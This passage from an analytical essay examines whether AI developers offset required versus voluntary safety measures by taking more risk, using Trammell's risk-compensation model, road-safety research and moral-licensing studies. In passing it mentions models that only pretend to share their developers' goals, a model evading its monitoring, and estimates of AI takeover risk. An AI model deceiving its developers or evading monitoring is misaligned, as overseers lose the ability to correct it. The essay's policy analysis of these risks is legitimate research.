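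The example does not hold when the required and voluntary measures serve different purposes. Suppose the law requires 6 units of incident reporting, and the developer voluntarily does 10 units of testing whether new models can help someone build a weapon. Reports of past incidents do not show what a new model can do, so the developer has no reason to cut the tests and ends up with 16 units in total. If 2 of the 6 required units duplicate the tests, it cuts 2 units of testing and ends up with 14.

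Required work can also make voluntary work more valuable. For example, an auditor who checks whether a company ran its promised tests gives the company a reason to run them. Comparing total safety budgets before and after a law would therefore be a poor test of crowding out. It would be better to check whether developers cut the particular activities that the law duplicates.

### Trammell's model of a developer choosing capability

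In the economic version described by Vrolix, people keep some of the safety a device gives them. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) offers a simple model of an AI developer in which a safety improvement can raise the risk of catastrophe above its original level. People outside the developer set the amount of safety, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, a single number that combines how capable its AI is and how widely it is deployed. The developer does no safety work of its own, so crowding out cannot occur.

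The AI either causes a catastrophe or is safe. The probability of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), which falls as capability rises and increases with safety. The payoff is 0 after a catastrophe and *C* + *k* after survival, where *k* is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximize

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

Increasing *C* raises the payoff after survival at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer adds capability until these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, even a little capability is too dangerous to be worthwhile, so the developer chooses *C* = 0. Otherwise, the probability of survival at the developer's best choice is exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

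When *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the probability of survival is 0.61. If *S* rises to 4 and the developer leaves *C* at 1, the probability rises to 0.78. But the developer's best choice is now *C* = 3, which lowers it to 0.47. The increase in *S* alone would add 0.17, but the change in *C* subtracts 0.31, so the offset rate is about 1.8.

When *S* doubles, *C* + *k* has to double too, from 2 to 4. Because *k* stays at 1, *C* rises from 1 to 3, so the developer more than doubles its capability. When *k* = 0, doubling safety exactly doubles capability, and the probability of survival stays at 0.37 whatever the value of *S*. This is Wilde's result, with an offset rate of 1. A negative *k* would mean that the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, and it would then offset only part of the safety gain. *Notes on risk compensation* treats a positive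 *k* as more typical.

The result also depends on capability having no upper limit. A limit might come from technology, cost or the law. The table gives the probability of survival for *k* = 1 with no limit and with two limits.

| Safety, *S* | Capability chosen with no limit | Survival with no limit | Survival with *C* limited to 3 | Survival with *C* limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
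| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

When the limit is 1, the developer has already reached it at *S* = 2, so any further safety reduces risk. When the limit is 3, more safety lowers the chance of survival until the developer reaches the limit, after which more safety raises that chance. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

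This suggests combining a required safeguard with a limit on the decisions a developer could use to offset it. *Notes on risk compensation* mentions policies that raise safety and cap capability together. None of the three American state laws sets such a cap.

The model concerns the probability of a catastrophe, but safety measures might also affect its size. *AI Safety* (2024) compares an AI safety measure to chalk that helps a climber get higher before she falls. If AI keeps becoming more powerful until some safeguard fails, and later failures do more damage, then a measure that only delays the failure makes the outcome worse. The argument depends on a failure eventually happening, which many safety measures are meant to prevent. The worse outcome also counts as offsetting only if the safeguard led the developer to build the more powerful system.

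### What the model implies about legal force

The formula *C* = *S* − *k* applies equally to required and voluntary safety. A developer that voluntarily raises *S* from 2 to 4 because a safeguard has become cheaper would also raise *C* from 1 to 3. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about required safeguards, but no reason to expect a higher offset rate for them than for voluntary ones.

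A difference does appear if developers adopt voluntary safeguards because they have become more worried about catastrophe, which the model represents as a higher *k*. Suppose *k* rises from 1 to 3 as the developer raises *S* from 2 to 4. The developer then leaves *C* at 1, and survival rises to 0.78. A law that raises *S* without changing anyone's mind leaves *k* at 1 and lowers survival to 0.47. But the first developer is more careful because of its worry, not because of the safeguard, so comparing the two developers would partly measure selection.

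Offsetting also depends on whether the developer believes the safeguard works. A developer may reject a safeguard because it costs too much or because its managers think it doesn't work, and the argument about unwilling developers applies only to the first reason. Managers who think a required filter is useless will not think it gives them extra safety to trade for capability. If the filter does work, and raises *S* from 2 to 4 while they continue to act as though it were 2, capability stays at 1 and survival rises to 0.78. Trammell therefore recommends safety work whose effectiveness people underestimate.

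The opposite mistake is dangerous. Suppose a developer technically complies with a rule by installing a filter that does nothing, but its managers believe that *S* has risen from 2 to 4. They raise *C* to 3 while *S* is still 2, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. This combination of hollow compliance and offsetting does more damage than either would alone. A commenter on the article made the related point that it is worth telling people when a measure reduces risk by much less than they think.

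There is little direct evidence that AI developers respond this way. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and adjusting a model's internal states, warns that its own methods could make people less concerned about models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and so encourage companies or countries to race harder. Both are plausible guesses by people close to the subject, but neither is supported by measurements.

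### Whether developers have restraint to relax

In the comments under Trammell's article, one reader objected that large offsets require "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers hold back a lot because of safety concerns. The reader did not think this was happening in 2024 and thought it might never happen. In the model, a developer that is already going as fast as it can cannot respond to a safeguard by going faster, so extra safety reduces risk.

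The same reader accepted that developers might become restrained later and that earlier safety work might then make them less cautious. But the reader expected much safety work to help companies agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement would lower the chance that a company with an unusually low estimate presses ahead while the others wait.

Trammell largely agreed about 2024. He replied that there was not much restraint yet, so the condition for strong offsetting mostly failed, but that this had a good chance of changing. If future systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks, safety concerns could lead developers to build far less capable systems than they otherwise would. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats capability restraint as separate from progress on safety, whereas the model links the two because progress on safety reduces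 the reason for restraint.

The objection from 2024 is weaker in 2026 because developers now have at least some restraint to relax. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved a planned model release after internal safety tests. If a required safeguard fixed the problem that kept a model from release, the developer could release the model, and the added risk from that release would offset part of the safeguard's benefit.

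The size of the possible offset still depends on how far developers are holding back. Suppose *k* = 1, the limit on capability is 1, and safety concerns keep a developer at 0.9. If *S* then rises to 4, the developer can add only 0.1 of capability before it reaches the limit, and the offset rate is about 0.11. A company that has delayed a release by two weeks can recover at most two weeks. One shelved model is evidence of restraint, but not enough to estimate an offset rate. The offset also depends on why a developer is holding back, since a company that fears lawsuits will relax only if the safeguard also reduces that fear.

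Another reason to doubt this view is that competition may already push developers to take more risk than they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that developers may value safety and still accept risks they would prefer to avoid, because slowing down would leave them behind their rivals. A developer in this position might welcome a required safeguard and want to keep all of the safety it brings.

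However, the developer may not be able to keep the added safety. If its rivals carry on as before, the same pressure that led it to accept the original risk will push it to offset the added safety by taking more risk to catch up. The argument about unwilling developers applies even if a developer dislikes its level of risk, as long as it prefers that level to the alternatives its rivals leave open.

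## The view that chosen safeguards are offset more

People sometimes take a precaution because they want to do something dangerous. A diver buys an air tank so that she can go deeper than one breath allows. Likewise, an AI developer might build a filter against dangerous requests so that it can release a model it considers too risky to release without one. In that case, the developer planned the riskier release, and therefore the offset, before building the filter.

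A developer that installs a filter only because a law requires it has no such plan. On this view, offset rates should be higher for chosen measures than for required ones, whereas the argument about unwilling developers implies the opposite.

### Adopting a safeguard in order to take more risk

Suppose a filter costs $4 million and two developers each value the added safety at $1 million. Developer A has finished a stronger model that it won't release without the filter, and it expects the model to earn $6 million. The filter is therefore worth $7 million to A, so A installs it. Developer B has no stronger model to release, so the filter is worth only $1 million to B, and B installs it only when the law requires it.

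Say each developer's current model carries 10 units of risk, the stronger model carries 15, and the filter removes 40 percent of the risk from either. If A kept its current model, its risk would fall from 10 to 6. A releases the stronger model instead, so its risk falls only to 9. A's risk was expected to fall by 4 units but falls by 1, so its offset rate is 0.75. B's risk falls to 6 and stays there, so its offset rate is 0.

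The difference comes from which developers install the filter. Any developer that could use it to release something valuable would already have installed it, so a law mainly affects developers that have less use for the filter.

Economists have found sorting of this kind in health insurance. In *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) used records of employees at a single firm and found that people differ in how they respond to having insurance, and that they choose their cover partly on this basis. Someone who would see a doctor far more often if the insurer paid has an extra reason to buy generous cover. Einav and colleagues point out that an analyst who ignores this sorting could overestimate how much a new high-deductible plan would cut spending. The people who choose such a plan are presumably those whose spending depends least on their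 insurance.

By analogy, the developers that volunteer for a safeguard may be the ones that respond to it most. The analogy is limited, though, because extra doctor visits don't endanger other people, and nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI developers.

B's refusal is also weaker evidence than it seems. It shows only that any gain from taking more risk behind the filter is worth less than $3 million to B, since otherwise B would have bought it. The extra risk could still be large. B might save $1 million by skipping a round of tests and add 5 units of risk, mostly to outsiders. Its offset rate would then be 1.25, higher than A's.

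The developers that refuse a filter may also include one that sees no need for it and has already released the stronger model. A law that makes this developer install the filter lowers its risk from 15 to 9, and the developer has no release left to bring forward.

*Notes on risk compensation* compares a safety improvement to a fall in the price of capability. Many safety frameworks explicitly tie the two together by allowing a developer to release a model above some capability threshold only with certain safeguards. A developer that follows such a rule offsets its safeguards by design, because it builds them in order to release a more capable model, although it may still be safer than a developer with no rule.

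Trammell suggests that training on human feedback made companies comfortable releasing more capable models. This is a conjecture of this kind, since no law required the training. However, the training also makes a model more reliable, which customers will pay for. Companies would have wanted it even if it had no effect on which models they were willing to release, so its wide use does not show why they adopted it.

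Timing is another reason to expect developers to offset chosen measures more than required ones. In one version of Trammell's model, the developer decides how capable its system will be before outsiders add safety, so it can't respond and none of the added safety is offset. A developer that chooses its own safeguard can plan it together with the system, whereas a developer facing a law that takes effect after its system is finished can adjust little until the next one. But lawmakers usually give notice, as Illinois did for its audits, so developers can often plan for a law too.

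*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which a safety breakthrough lets companies take on riskier systems to outcompete their rivals, until the added risk cancels the whole safety benefit. The result would be the same whether or not a law had imposed the breakthrough, so the scenario shows how companies might offset a chosen measure, but not that they would offset it more than a required one.

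### Imposed and purchased safety devices

*The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) analyses devices that a government requires and devices that people choose to buy as separate cases. It distinguishes two kinds of technology. *Loss mitigation* makes an accident less harmful, as an airbag does. *Probability reduction* makes an accident less likely at a given level of care, as better brakes do.

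In the model, each person chooses how careful to be by weighing the effort against the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident times its size. Loss mitigation always makes people less careful, because avoiding an accident is worth less when accidents do less harm. Probability reduction can make people more or less careful. A driver with better brakes may gain more from staying alert, because she can now prevent collisions that she could once only see coming. Rumble strips, which shake a car that drifts off the road, make alertness less valuable and may lead drivers to take fewer rest breaks.

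One of Hoy and Polborn's numerical examples concerns an improvement in the treatment of a disease, which reduces the loss from falling ill from 10 to 9. The improvement is imposed and costs nothing. A person's chance of falling ill depends on her own care, *p*, and on the average care of everyone else, *q*:

probability = 0.4 − 0.3*p* − 0.7*q*.

Taking care costs her 5*p*². With a loss of *L*, increasing *p* slightly saves her 0.3*L* per unit and costs her 10*p* per unit, so she chooses *p* = 0.03*L*, where the two are equal. Everyone in the model is alike and makes the same choice.

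| | Loss of 10 | Loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Probability of illness | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Expected loss | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Cost of care | 0.45 | 0.365 |
| Total cost per person | 1.45 | 1.535 |

If people stayed as careful as before, the expected loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.90. Instead it rises to 1.17, an offset rate of 2.7. The added loss outweighs the effort people save, so the free improvement in treatment leaves everyone worse off.

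This happens because most of the benefit of a person's care goes to others, and she ignores that part when she decides how careful to be. Hoy and Polborn also describe a case where a person's risk depends only on her own care. The expected loss again rises, from 2 to 2.7, but people save effort worth 0.95 to them, so the total of expected loss and effort falls from 7 to 6.75. A high offset rate therefore doesn't prove that people are worse off. AI developers are closer to the first case, since much of the harm from their systems would fall on others.

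Hoy and Polborn conclude that people buy more loss mitigation than is best for everyone. The buyer of an airbag considers its price and her own protection, but not the danger to other road users when she drives less carefully. People also buy too much probability reduction if the device lowers the value of care. If it raises the value of care, they buy too little, because they ignore the benefit to others when they become more careful. Hoy and Polborn would therefore tax devices that reduce care and subsidise those that increase it.

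This is weaker support for the view than it may appear, because care in the model depends on how good the technology is, not on who chose it. In the model, a driver who bought an airbag and a driver whose government required the same airbag drive equally carefully, so the offset rate for a given device is the same. "Too much" also means more than would be best for society, which is not a comparison between volunteers and people under a mandate.

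The model does suggest that, without intervention, people adopt too many of the devices that make them less careful and too few of those that make them more careful. Applied to AI, a developer might buy too much liability insurance, which reduces its own loss after an accident. It might also rely too heavily on an automatic monitor that makes manual checks seem unnecessary, and spend too little on tools that make each hour of testing reveal more. A well-designed law could require the testing tools, but a badly designed one could require the monitor. Hoy and Polborn question the common practice of mandating devices that make people less careful.

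Only the developer's own losses matter in this reasoning. In the model, an emergency procedure that protects strangers but leaves the developer's legal bills and reputation unchanged would not make the developer less careful.

### Moral licensing

In a psychological version of the view, offsetting can occur even if the safeguard does not reduce risk. *Moral licensing* is the finding that people who have done something good are more willing to behave badly afterwards, as if they had earned credit. In the original demonstration, published by Monin and Miller in 2001, participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. A manager who volunteered to pay for a safeguard might similarly feel entitled to approve a risky release, while one who merely obeyed the law would have earned no credit.

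Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2011), in *Do Good Deeds Make Bad People?*, compared voluntary and compulsory good deeds directly. They took 185 master's students in Montpellier, 123 from business courses and 62 from environmental ones, and assumed that the environmental students cared more about the environment for its own sake. Some students read that their university would make them spend an hour a week for a month on an environmental programme. Others read that they could join such a programme and said whether they would. A control group read about neither. All of them then decided how much of a €30 prize they would give to an environmental organisation if they won it. One student in each group of 30 won. Their average donations were as follows.

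| | Environmental students | Business students |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | €9.80 | €12.22 |
| Compulsory deed | €7.04 | €13.55 |
| Voluntary deed, accepted | €10.77 | €5.21 |
| Voluntary deed, refused | €12.13 | €10.52 |

Business students who accepted the voluntary deed gave less than half as much as those in the control group. Environmental students gave less than their control group after the compulsory deed. Clot and colleagues concluded that a voluntary deed licenses people who were not already motivated, and a compulsory deed licenses people who were.

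The compelled business students gave slightly more than the control group. If business students represent developers with little interest in safety, this result contradicts the argument that unwilling developers offset required measures more. If environmental students represent safety-minded developers, a law could weaken these developers' other efforts even when it requires something they would have done anyway.

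However, the evidence for the two halves of the result is uneven. The significance tests compared the two kinds of student with each other, not with their own control groups. The environmental students' drop of €2.76 after the compulsory deed is smaller than its standard error of about €3.00, so it could easily be chance. The drop among business students is larger, but about half of those offered the deed turned it down, and those who accepted may differ from those who refused. Counting everyone who received the offer avoids that problem, and business students then gave about €8 on average, still well below €12.22. The students also only imagined the programme, and saying yes required nothing of them.

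*Do good deeds make bad people?*, the version Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez published in 2016, reports in its abstract that how the deed came about did not seem to influence licensing overall, though the two groups still reacted in opposite ways. Clot's *Self-licensing and financial rewards*, which describes a separate experiment on paid and unpaid environmental tasks, found that an unpaid task seemed to license selfish behaviour afterwards and that payment weakened the effect. This fits the idea that people earn less credit for what a law makes them do, because payment, like compulsion, gives a person a reason for the deed other than her own goodness.

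Moral licensing has replicated poorly. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign that null results were missing from the literature. In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. Of 25 findings, 73 percent had originally shown licensing, but only 8 percent (two findings, one of them marginal) did so in the replications. Another 20 percent showed the reverse, with a good deed leading to more good behaviour, and the rest showed no effect.

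The failures may partly reflect the online setting. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments and corrected for missing null results. It found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when other people could observe the participants and almost exactly zero when nobody could. If that holds up, people use good deeds more to manage their reputations than to feel good about themselves. AI developers usually announce their voluntary safeguards, so they resemble the observed participants. However, many people are involved in a company's release decision, and it may not follow the psychology of any one of them.

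The kind of behaviour that follows the good deed also seems to matter. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 217 results and found reliable licensing only where studies measured wrongdoing, such as cheating. They found none where studies measured a failure to do good, such as giving less to charity, which is what Clot and colleagues measured. Releasing a dangerous model is closer to cheating than to giving less. But Ferguson and colleagues also found that people who agree to a small helpful request become more likely to agree to a larger one, and that this effect was stronger than licensing. A developer's first voluntary safeguard could therefore lead to a second instead of a riskier release.

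### Whether the cautious adopt more

The main objection to this view is that people who volunteer for protection tend to be cautious. Insurance researchers call this advantageous selection. *Testing for selection bias and moral hazard in private health insurance* explains that people who dislike risk may be more likely both to buy insurance and to try to avoid losses once insured. A developer that voluntarily installs a filter may likewise test its models the longest, while developers that skip the filter may release early and test little.

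The objection is plausible, but a cautious developer can still have a high offset rate. It holds back more, so a safeguard frees it to do more. In Trammell's model, when safety rises from 2 to 4, a developer with *k* = 1 sees its chance of survival fall from 0.61 to 0.47, an offset rate of about 1.8. For a more cautious developer, with *k* = 1.5, the chance falls from 0.78 to 0.54, a rate of about 3.3. The more cautious developer is safer both before and after, yet offsets more. The exact numbers depend on a very simple model with no limit on capability, but they show that evidence of volunteers' caution would not settle which kind of measure developers offset more.

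People who choose a safety measure are not necessarily cautious. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, extended the earlier theory to drivers who differ from one another. Some drivers may find paying attention especially tiring, and they are likely to buy a lane-departure warning that monitors their lane position for them. Drivers who fear accidents more than others do may want more protection and also drive more carefully. Selection can therefore distort a comparison of buyers with non-buyers in either direction, although data on the same drivers before and after they change cars can help correct for it. Among AI developers, an automatic monitor could appeal both to managers worried about misuse and to managers tired of waiting for manual reviews.

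A developer that was cautious when it adopted a safeguard may also make less cautious choices later. The managers who installed the filter may leave, or a rival may release a stronger model and give the developer more reason to avoid delay. The developer may also withdraw the measure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

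Withdrawing a safeguard can make an earlier offset much worse, although the withdrawal is not itself offsetting, because the safeguard is gone. Developer A began with a risk of 10, and the filter allowed it to release the stronger model at a risk of 9. If A later switches off the filter to save money and keeps the stronger model on the market, its risk rises to 15, higher than if it had never adopted the filter. A law that required the filter would hold the risk at 9, even if A had first installed the filter only so that it could release the stronger model.

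## The view that the kind of measure matters more than its legal force

A third view holds that the offset rate depends on what a safeguard does, not on whether the law requires it. For example, if a developer has a working filter against dangerous requests, its managers will decide when to release the next model and how much freedom to give it in the same way whether they chose to install the filter or had to. On this view, a law matters only because it changes which safeguards developers have.

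### Why legal force can drop out of the decision

No published source appears to contain the derivation that follows. It adds a cost to the model in *Notes on risk compensation*, where a developer with an amount of safety *S* chooses its capability *C*. Let the developer pay *c*(*S*) for the safety, whether it chose *S* or a law imposed it. The cost can include engineers' pay, delay or the annoyance of dealing with a regulator. The developer then picks *C* to maximize

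exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*) − *c*(*S*),

where *k* is again how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. Changing *C* doesn't change *c*(*S*), so the cost has no influence on which *C* is best. For any *S* above *k* the answer is *C* = *S* − *k*, as it was without the cost. It depends on the amount of safety and on how much the developer has to lose, but not on why the safety is there.

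Suppose two developers both have *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, and a safeguard would raise *S* to 4. Before costs, the safeguard raises the best payoff either developer can get from 1.21 to 1.89, a gain of 0.68. One developer can install it at a cost of 0.5 and does so voluntarily. For the other, the cost is 0.9, which exceeds the gain, so it waits until a law requires the safeguard. Both then raise *C* from 1 to 3, and the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47 for both. As the argument about unwilling developers implies, the second developer trades away safety it never wanted, but the volunteer makes the same trade.

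The result holds for any formula in which the cost is separate from the choice of capability. In practice the two may not be separate, because compliance can take staff or computing power that the developer needs for capability work. If the second developer has only enough engineers left to reach *C* = 2, its probability of survival is 0.61 instead of 0.47. A developer that adopts a measure voluntarily can wait until it has engineers to spare, while a legal deadline may come when engineers are scarce, so this exception would make developers offset required measures less.

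The cost of safety may also grow with capability, as in the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. A filter that checks every request costs more to run as more people use the system. If the safeguard in the example costs an extra 0.1 for each unit of capability, the developer's best choice falls from 3 to about 2.3.

A burdensome rule can have the opposite effect if its cost reduces what the developer would keep if it survives, because the developer then has less to lose in a catastrophe. A cost of 0.5 has the same effect as lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5, and it raises *C* to 3.5.

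The result also fails if the law caps *C* as well as raising *S*, because a capped developer keeps more of the gain than an uncapped volunteer. A volunteer under the same cap would keep just as much, so the cap causes the difference, not the legal requirement to adopt the safeguard.

Beliefs about the safeguard are another exception, since a developer may trust a filter less because someone else designed it, or more because officials approved it. Trammell distinguishes such beliefs from general disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which has little effect on the logic. Disagreement about how much the extra safety work achieves matters more.

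Developers who adopt measures voluntarily may also differ from those compelled to adopt them, for instance by worrying more about catastrophe. Any gap between the two groups would then partly reflect selection.

This view has more difficulty with the possibility that people behave differently because they chose a measure. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers at two stores who had the same goal of stopping completely at intersections at least 80 percent of the time. Drivers at one store helped set the goal, while management assigned it at the other. Both groups met it, but the drivers who helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. That would be a negative offset rate for a chosen goal, which the derivation rules out for developers that differ only in whether they chose. However, the two stores may have differed in other ways, and the goal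 came from an employer, not a law. Garza and colleagues also mention that people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it kept further away from others than people without masks did, but this could be selection, since cautious people may do both.

### Hedlund's conditions

If legal force matters little, something else has to explain why people offset some safety measures and not others. James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, proposed four conditions for offsetting in a review of risk compensation that he gave as a conference lecture in 2000. People have to notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, they are unlikely to offset the measure.

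Vrolix's review for Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, explains how the conditions apply to driving. Drivers notice better brakes because they feel the difference when they slow down. A measure can affect them by making the task easier or by making them feel safer. Their motives include needs, preferences and habits. Traffic laws nominally restrict drivers, but police enforce few of them rigorously, so drivers keep a lot of freedom. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, similarly treats a motive as necessary but not sufficient, because a driver must also be able to compensate.

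None of the four conditions depends on whether a law required the measure. Legal force could still matter through them, for example if the same law also restricted what people did next.

*Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) attributes to Elvik, another road-safety researcher, the objection that a target level of risk can be made to fit any accident figures. Hedlund's conditions partly answer this objection because they let a researcher commit to a prediction before seeing the figures. But the conditions have no scale, so a researcher who expected offsetting and found none could still decide afterwards that the motive had been weak.

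*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) directly challenges the condition about noticing. Participants were told that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although they did not think of the helmet as protection and it could not have protected them in the task. If that is right, people can respond to a safeguard without being aware of it. This isn't offsetting in the strict sense, because the helmet provided no risk reduction to offset. It is also unclear whether a cue of this kind would influence a company's release decision, which many people prepare over weeks.

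There is better evidence that the kind of measure matters. According to the review for Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, Lund and O'Neill, Sagberg and colleagues, and Harless and Hoffer all found more offsetting for measures that prevent crashes than for those that make crashes less harmful. Drivers responded more to anti-lock brakes, for instance, than to airbags. Lund and O'Neill's explanation was that drivers get immediate feedback from the first kind and usually none from the second. This does not fit well with Hoy and Polborn's theory, in which protection against injury always makes people less careful. Their model assumes that people know how much a device protects them, but most drivers never find out how much their airbag does.

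### Four AI measures under the conditions

The table applies Hedlund's conditions to four measures that a developer might adopt or a law might require. A *misuse filter* blocks requests for help with tasks such as building weapons. A *release limit* keeps a model from the general public, for example by restricting it to approved customers. Nobody appears to have applied the conditions to AI developers, so the entries are inferences from how each measure works.

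| Measure | Do managers notice it? | Does it make the system seem safer? | Is there a motive to use the gain? | What stays free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Not through publication alone | Little, if there is no gain | Whatever the framework doesn't limit |
| Incident report | Yes | No, it may reveal a danger | Little, and perhaps a reason for more care | Most decisions |
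| Misuse filter | Yes | Yes | Strong if fear of misuse is delaying a release | Release date, autonomy, internal use |
| Release limit | Yes | Yes, because fewer people can misuse the model | Strong, because the limit costs sales | Internal use, and autonomy for approved customers |

The filter is the only one of the four that clearly meets every condition. It also gives feedback, since managers can see each week how many requests it blocked. How strongly they respond should depend on what was holding them back. Adapting earlier work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen, Elvik proposed, among other factors, that people respond more to a measure if they were already adjusting to the risk it reduces. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when it is widened. Similarly, a developer that has delayed a model because of the model's knowledge of biology can release it once a filter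 for biology works. If the model is late because the developer is short of chips, the filter won't speed up the release.

A release limit meets the first three conditions but removes the most obvious way of offsetting. The developer can still respond elsewhere, perhaps by giving the model more autonomy inside the company before release. Hedlund describes a similar response in ice hockey and American football, where players must wear protective equipment. Some players responded by playing more violently within the rules, and in some cases the sport then tightened its rules. The equivalent for AI would be to require a filter and also limit the autonomy of the filtered system. Whether the developer had adopted the filter voluntarily would matter less than whether it could still use the filter to justify new risks.

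These differences can mislead anyone comparing required measures with voluntary ones. The American state laws mostly require frameworks and reports, while developers largely decide for themselves which filters to build. If developers offset filters but have nothing to offset in a report, voluntary measures will show a higher offset rate even if legal force has no effect. A fair test would compare measures of the same kind, such as a required filter with a voluntary one.

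### Whether disclosure creates any safety to spend

Publishing an existing framework does not immediately change a developer's safeguards. In the derivation, *S* stays the same, so *C* does too. The offset rate is undefined because there is no expected risk reduction to divide by.

Much of SB 53 may require little that some large developers weren't already doing. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company has an interest in describing its own practices favourably, and following a practice doesn't show that it reduces risk. Still, if the description is roughly accurate, the law added little safety that these companies could offset by taking more risks.

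Disclosure can raise *S* indirectly. Anthropic, responding to a policy report on AI transparency, argued that openness can add to the evidence about a new technology, increase consumers' trust and encourage useful competition among companies. A developer whose framework looks weak beside a rival's might improve its tests. That would be a real gain in safety, which the developer could offset like any other. But several steps separate the law from that gain, and a careful estimate of the expected benefit would have to account for each.

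A duty to publish can also keep *S* from falling. Anthropic later said that SB 53 ensures developers can't quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition grows. That protection covers only what a developer puts in the binding document. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with the law and keeps a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that may go further. The compliance framework is a hybrid measure, and the voluntary policy is a chosen one. A developer with both can weaken its voluntary policy while fully complying with its framework.

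Publishing a framework may reassure managers or customers without making anything safer. If managers act as though *S* has risen, they will raise *C* with no matching increase in protection. An incident report is more likely to have the opposite effect. Managers who read about how a model evaded its monitoring may conclude that *S* is lower than they thought and hold the next model back. An estimate based on safeguards alone would miss this benefit.

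California may move beyond disclosure. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November 2026 the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. A standard that forced developers to strengthen their safeguards would create the surplus that disclosure mostly doesn't. If the kind of measure matters more than its legal force, offsetting would be a bigger concern under such a law than under SB 53, even though both would be equally binding.

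### Safeguards adopted to satisfy outsiders

All of this assumes that the safeguard works. Buck Shlegeris gives a reason to doubt that in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. He starts from a simple model in which a developer will give up a certain amount of usefulness for safety and picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. He thinks this fits a reasonable developer that is rushing because of a competitor, and also one that bargains with safety-minded staff, if the staff choose the measures.

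The picture fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators or the public. The developer then aims to satisfy them, and how well a measure works has much less bearing on whether the developer adopts it. Suppose a developer has the resources for only one of two measures. Better monitoring of its internal systems would remove 3 units of risk, but outsiders could not check it. A new review committee would remove half a unit and produce a clear annual report. A developer worried about the risk chooses the monitoring, but one that needs to satisfy a legislature may choose the committee.

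Redwood Research argues that laws add further distortions, because legislators have to pick countermeasures in advance and favour ones that outsiders can verify, and because companies lobby to change the text. A limit on the total risk a company may impose would avoid much of this, because the company would then look for the cheapest real reductions. Shlegeris doesn't expect such a limit to work, because he thinks companies will run risks of AI takeover of perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year, which would shock regulators if they believed it. He therefore expects any official assessment that shows a company safely under the limit to be wrong. Only this objection to a risk limit depends on his own very high estimate of the risk.

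If he is right about outside pressure, the main problem with required measures is hollow compliance rather than offsetting. A developer can offset a safeguard only if it believes the safeguard has made something safer. Managers who set up a committee to please a legislature know roughly how much safety it adds, just as a surgical team knows whether it did the checks it ticked off. The committee adds almost none, so they have no reason to release a model sooner because of it. The regulator's forecast is still wrong, because the committee removes half a unit of risk when the regulator may have assumed 3. The exception is a developer that believes its own hollow measure works and raises *C*, which is the dangerous combination described earlier.

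The argument is about who a measure has to satisfy and how well they can judge it, so it isn't strictly about legal force either. Customers, investors and employees can push a developer into a voluntary measure that looks better than it works, and Shlegeris includes criticism from a company's own staff among these pressures. A law can also have a well-informed enforcer. Still, hollow compliance should be more common among required measures, because they always have to satisfy an outsider and voluntary ones sometimes don't. Shlegeris offers this as reasoning and gives no data on how often hollow compliance happens.

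### How data could separate the two

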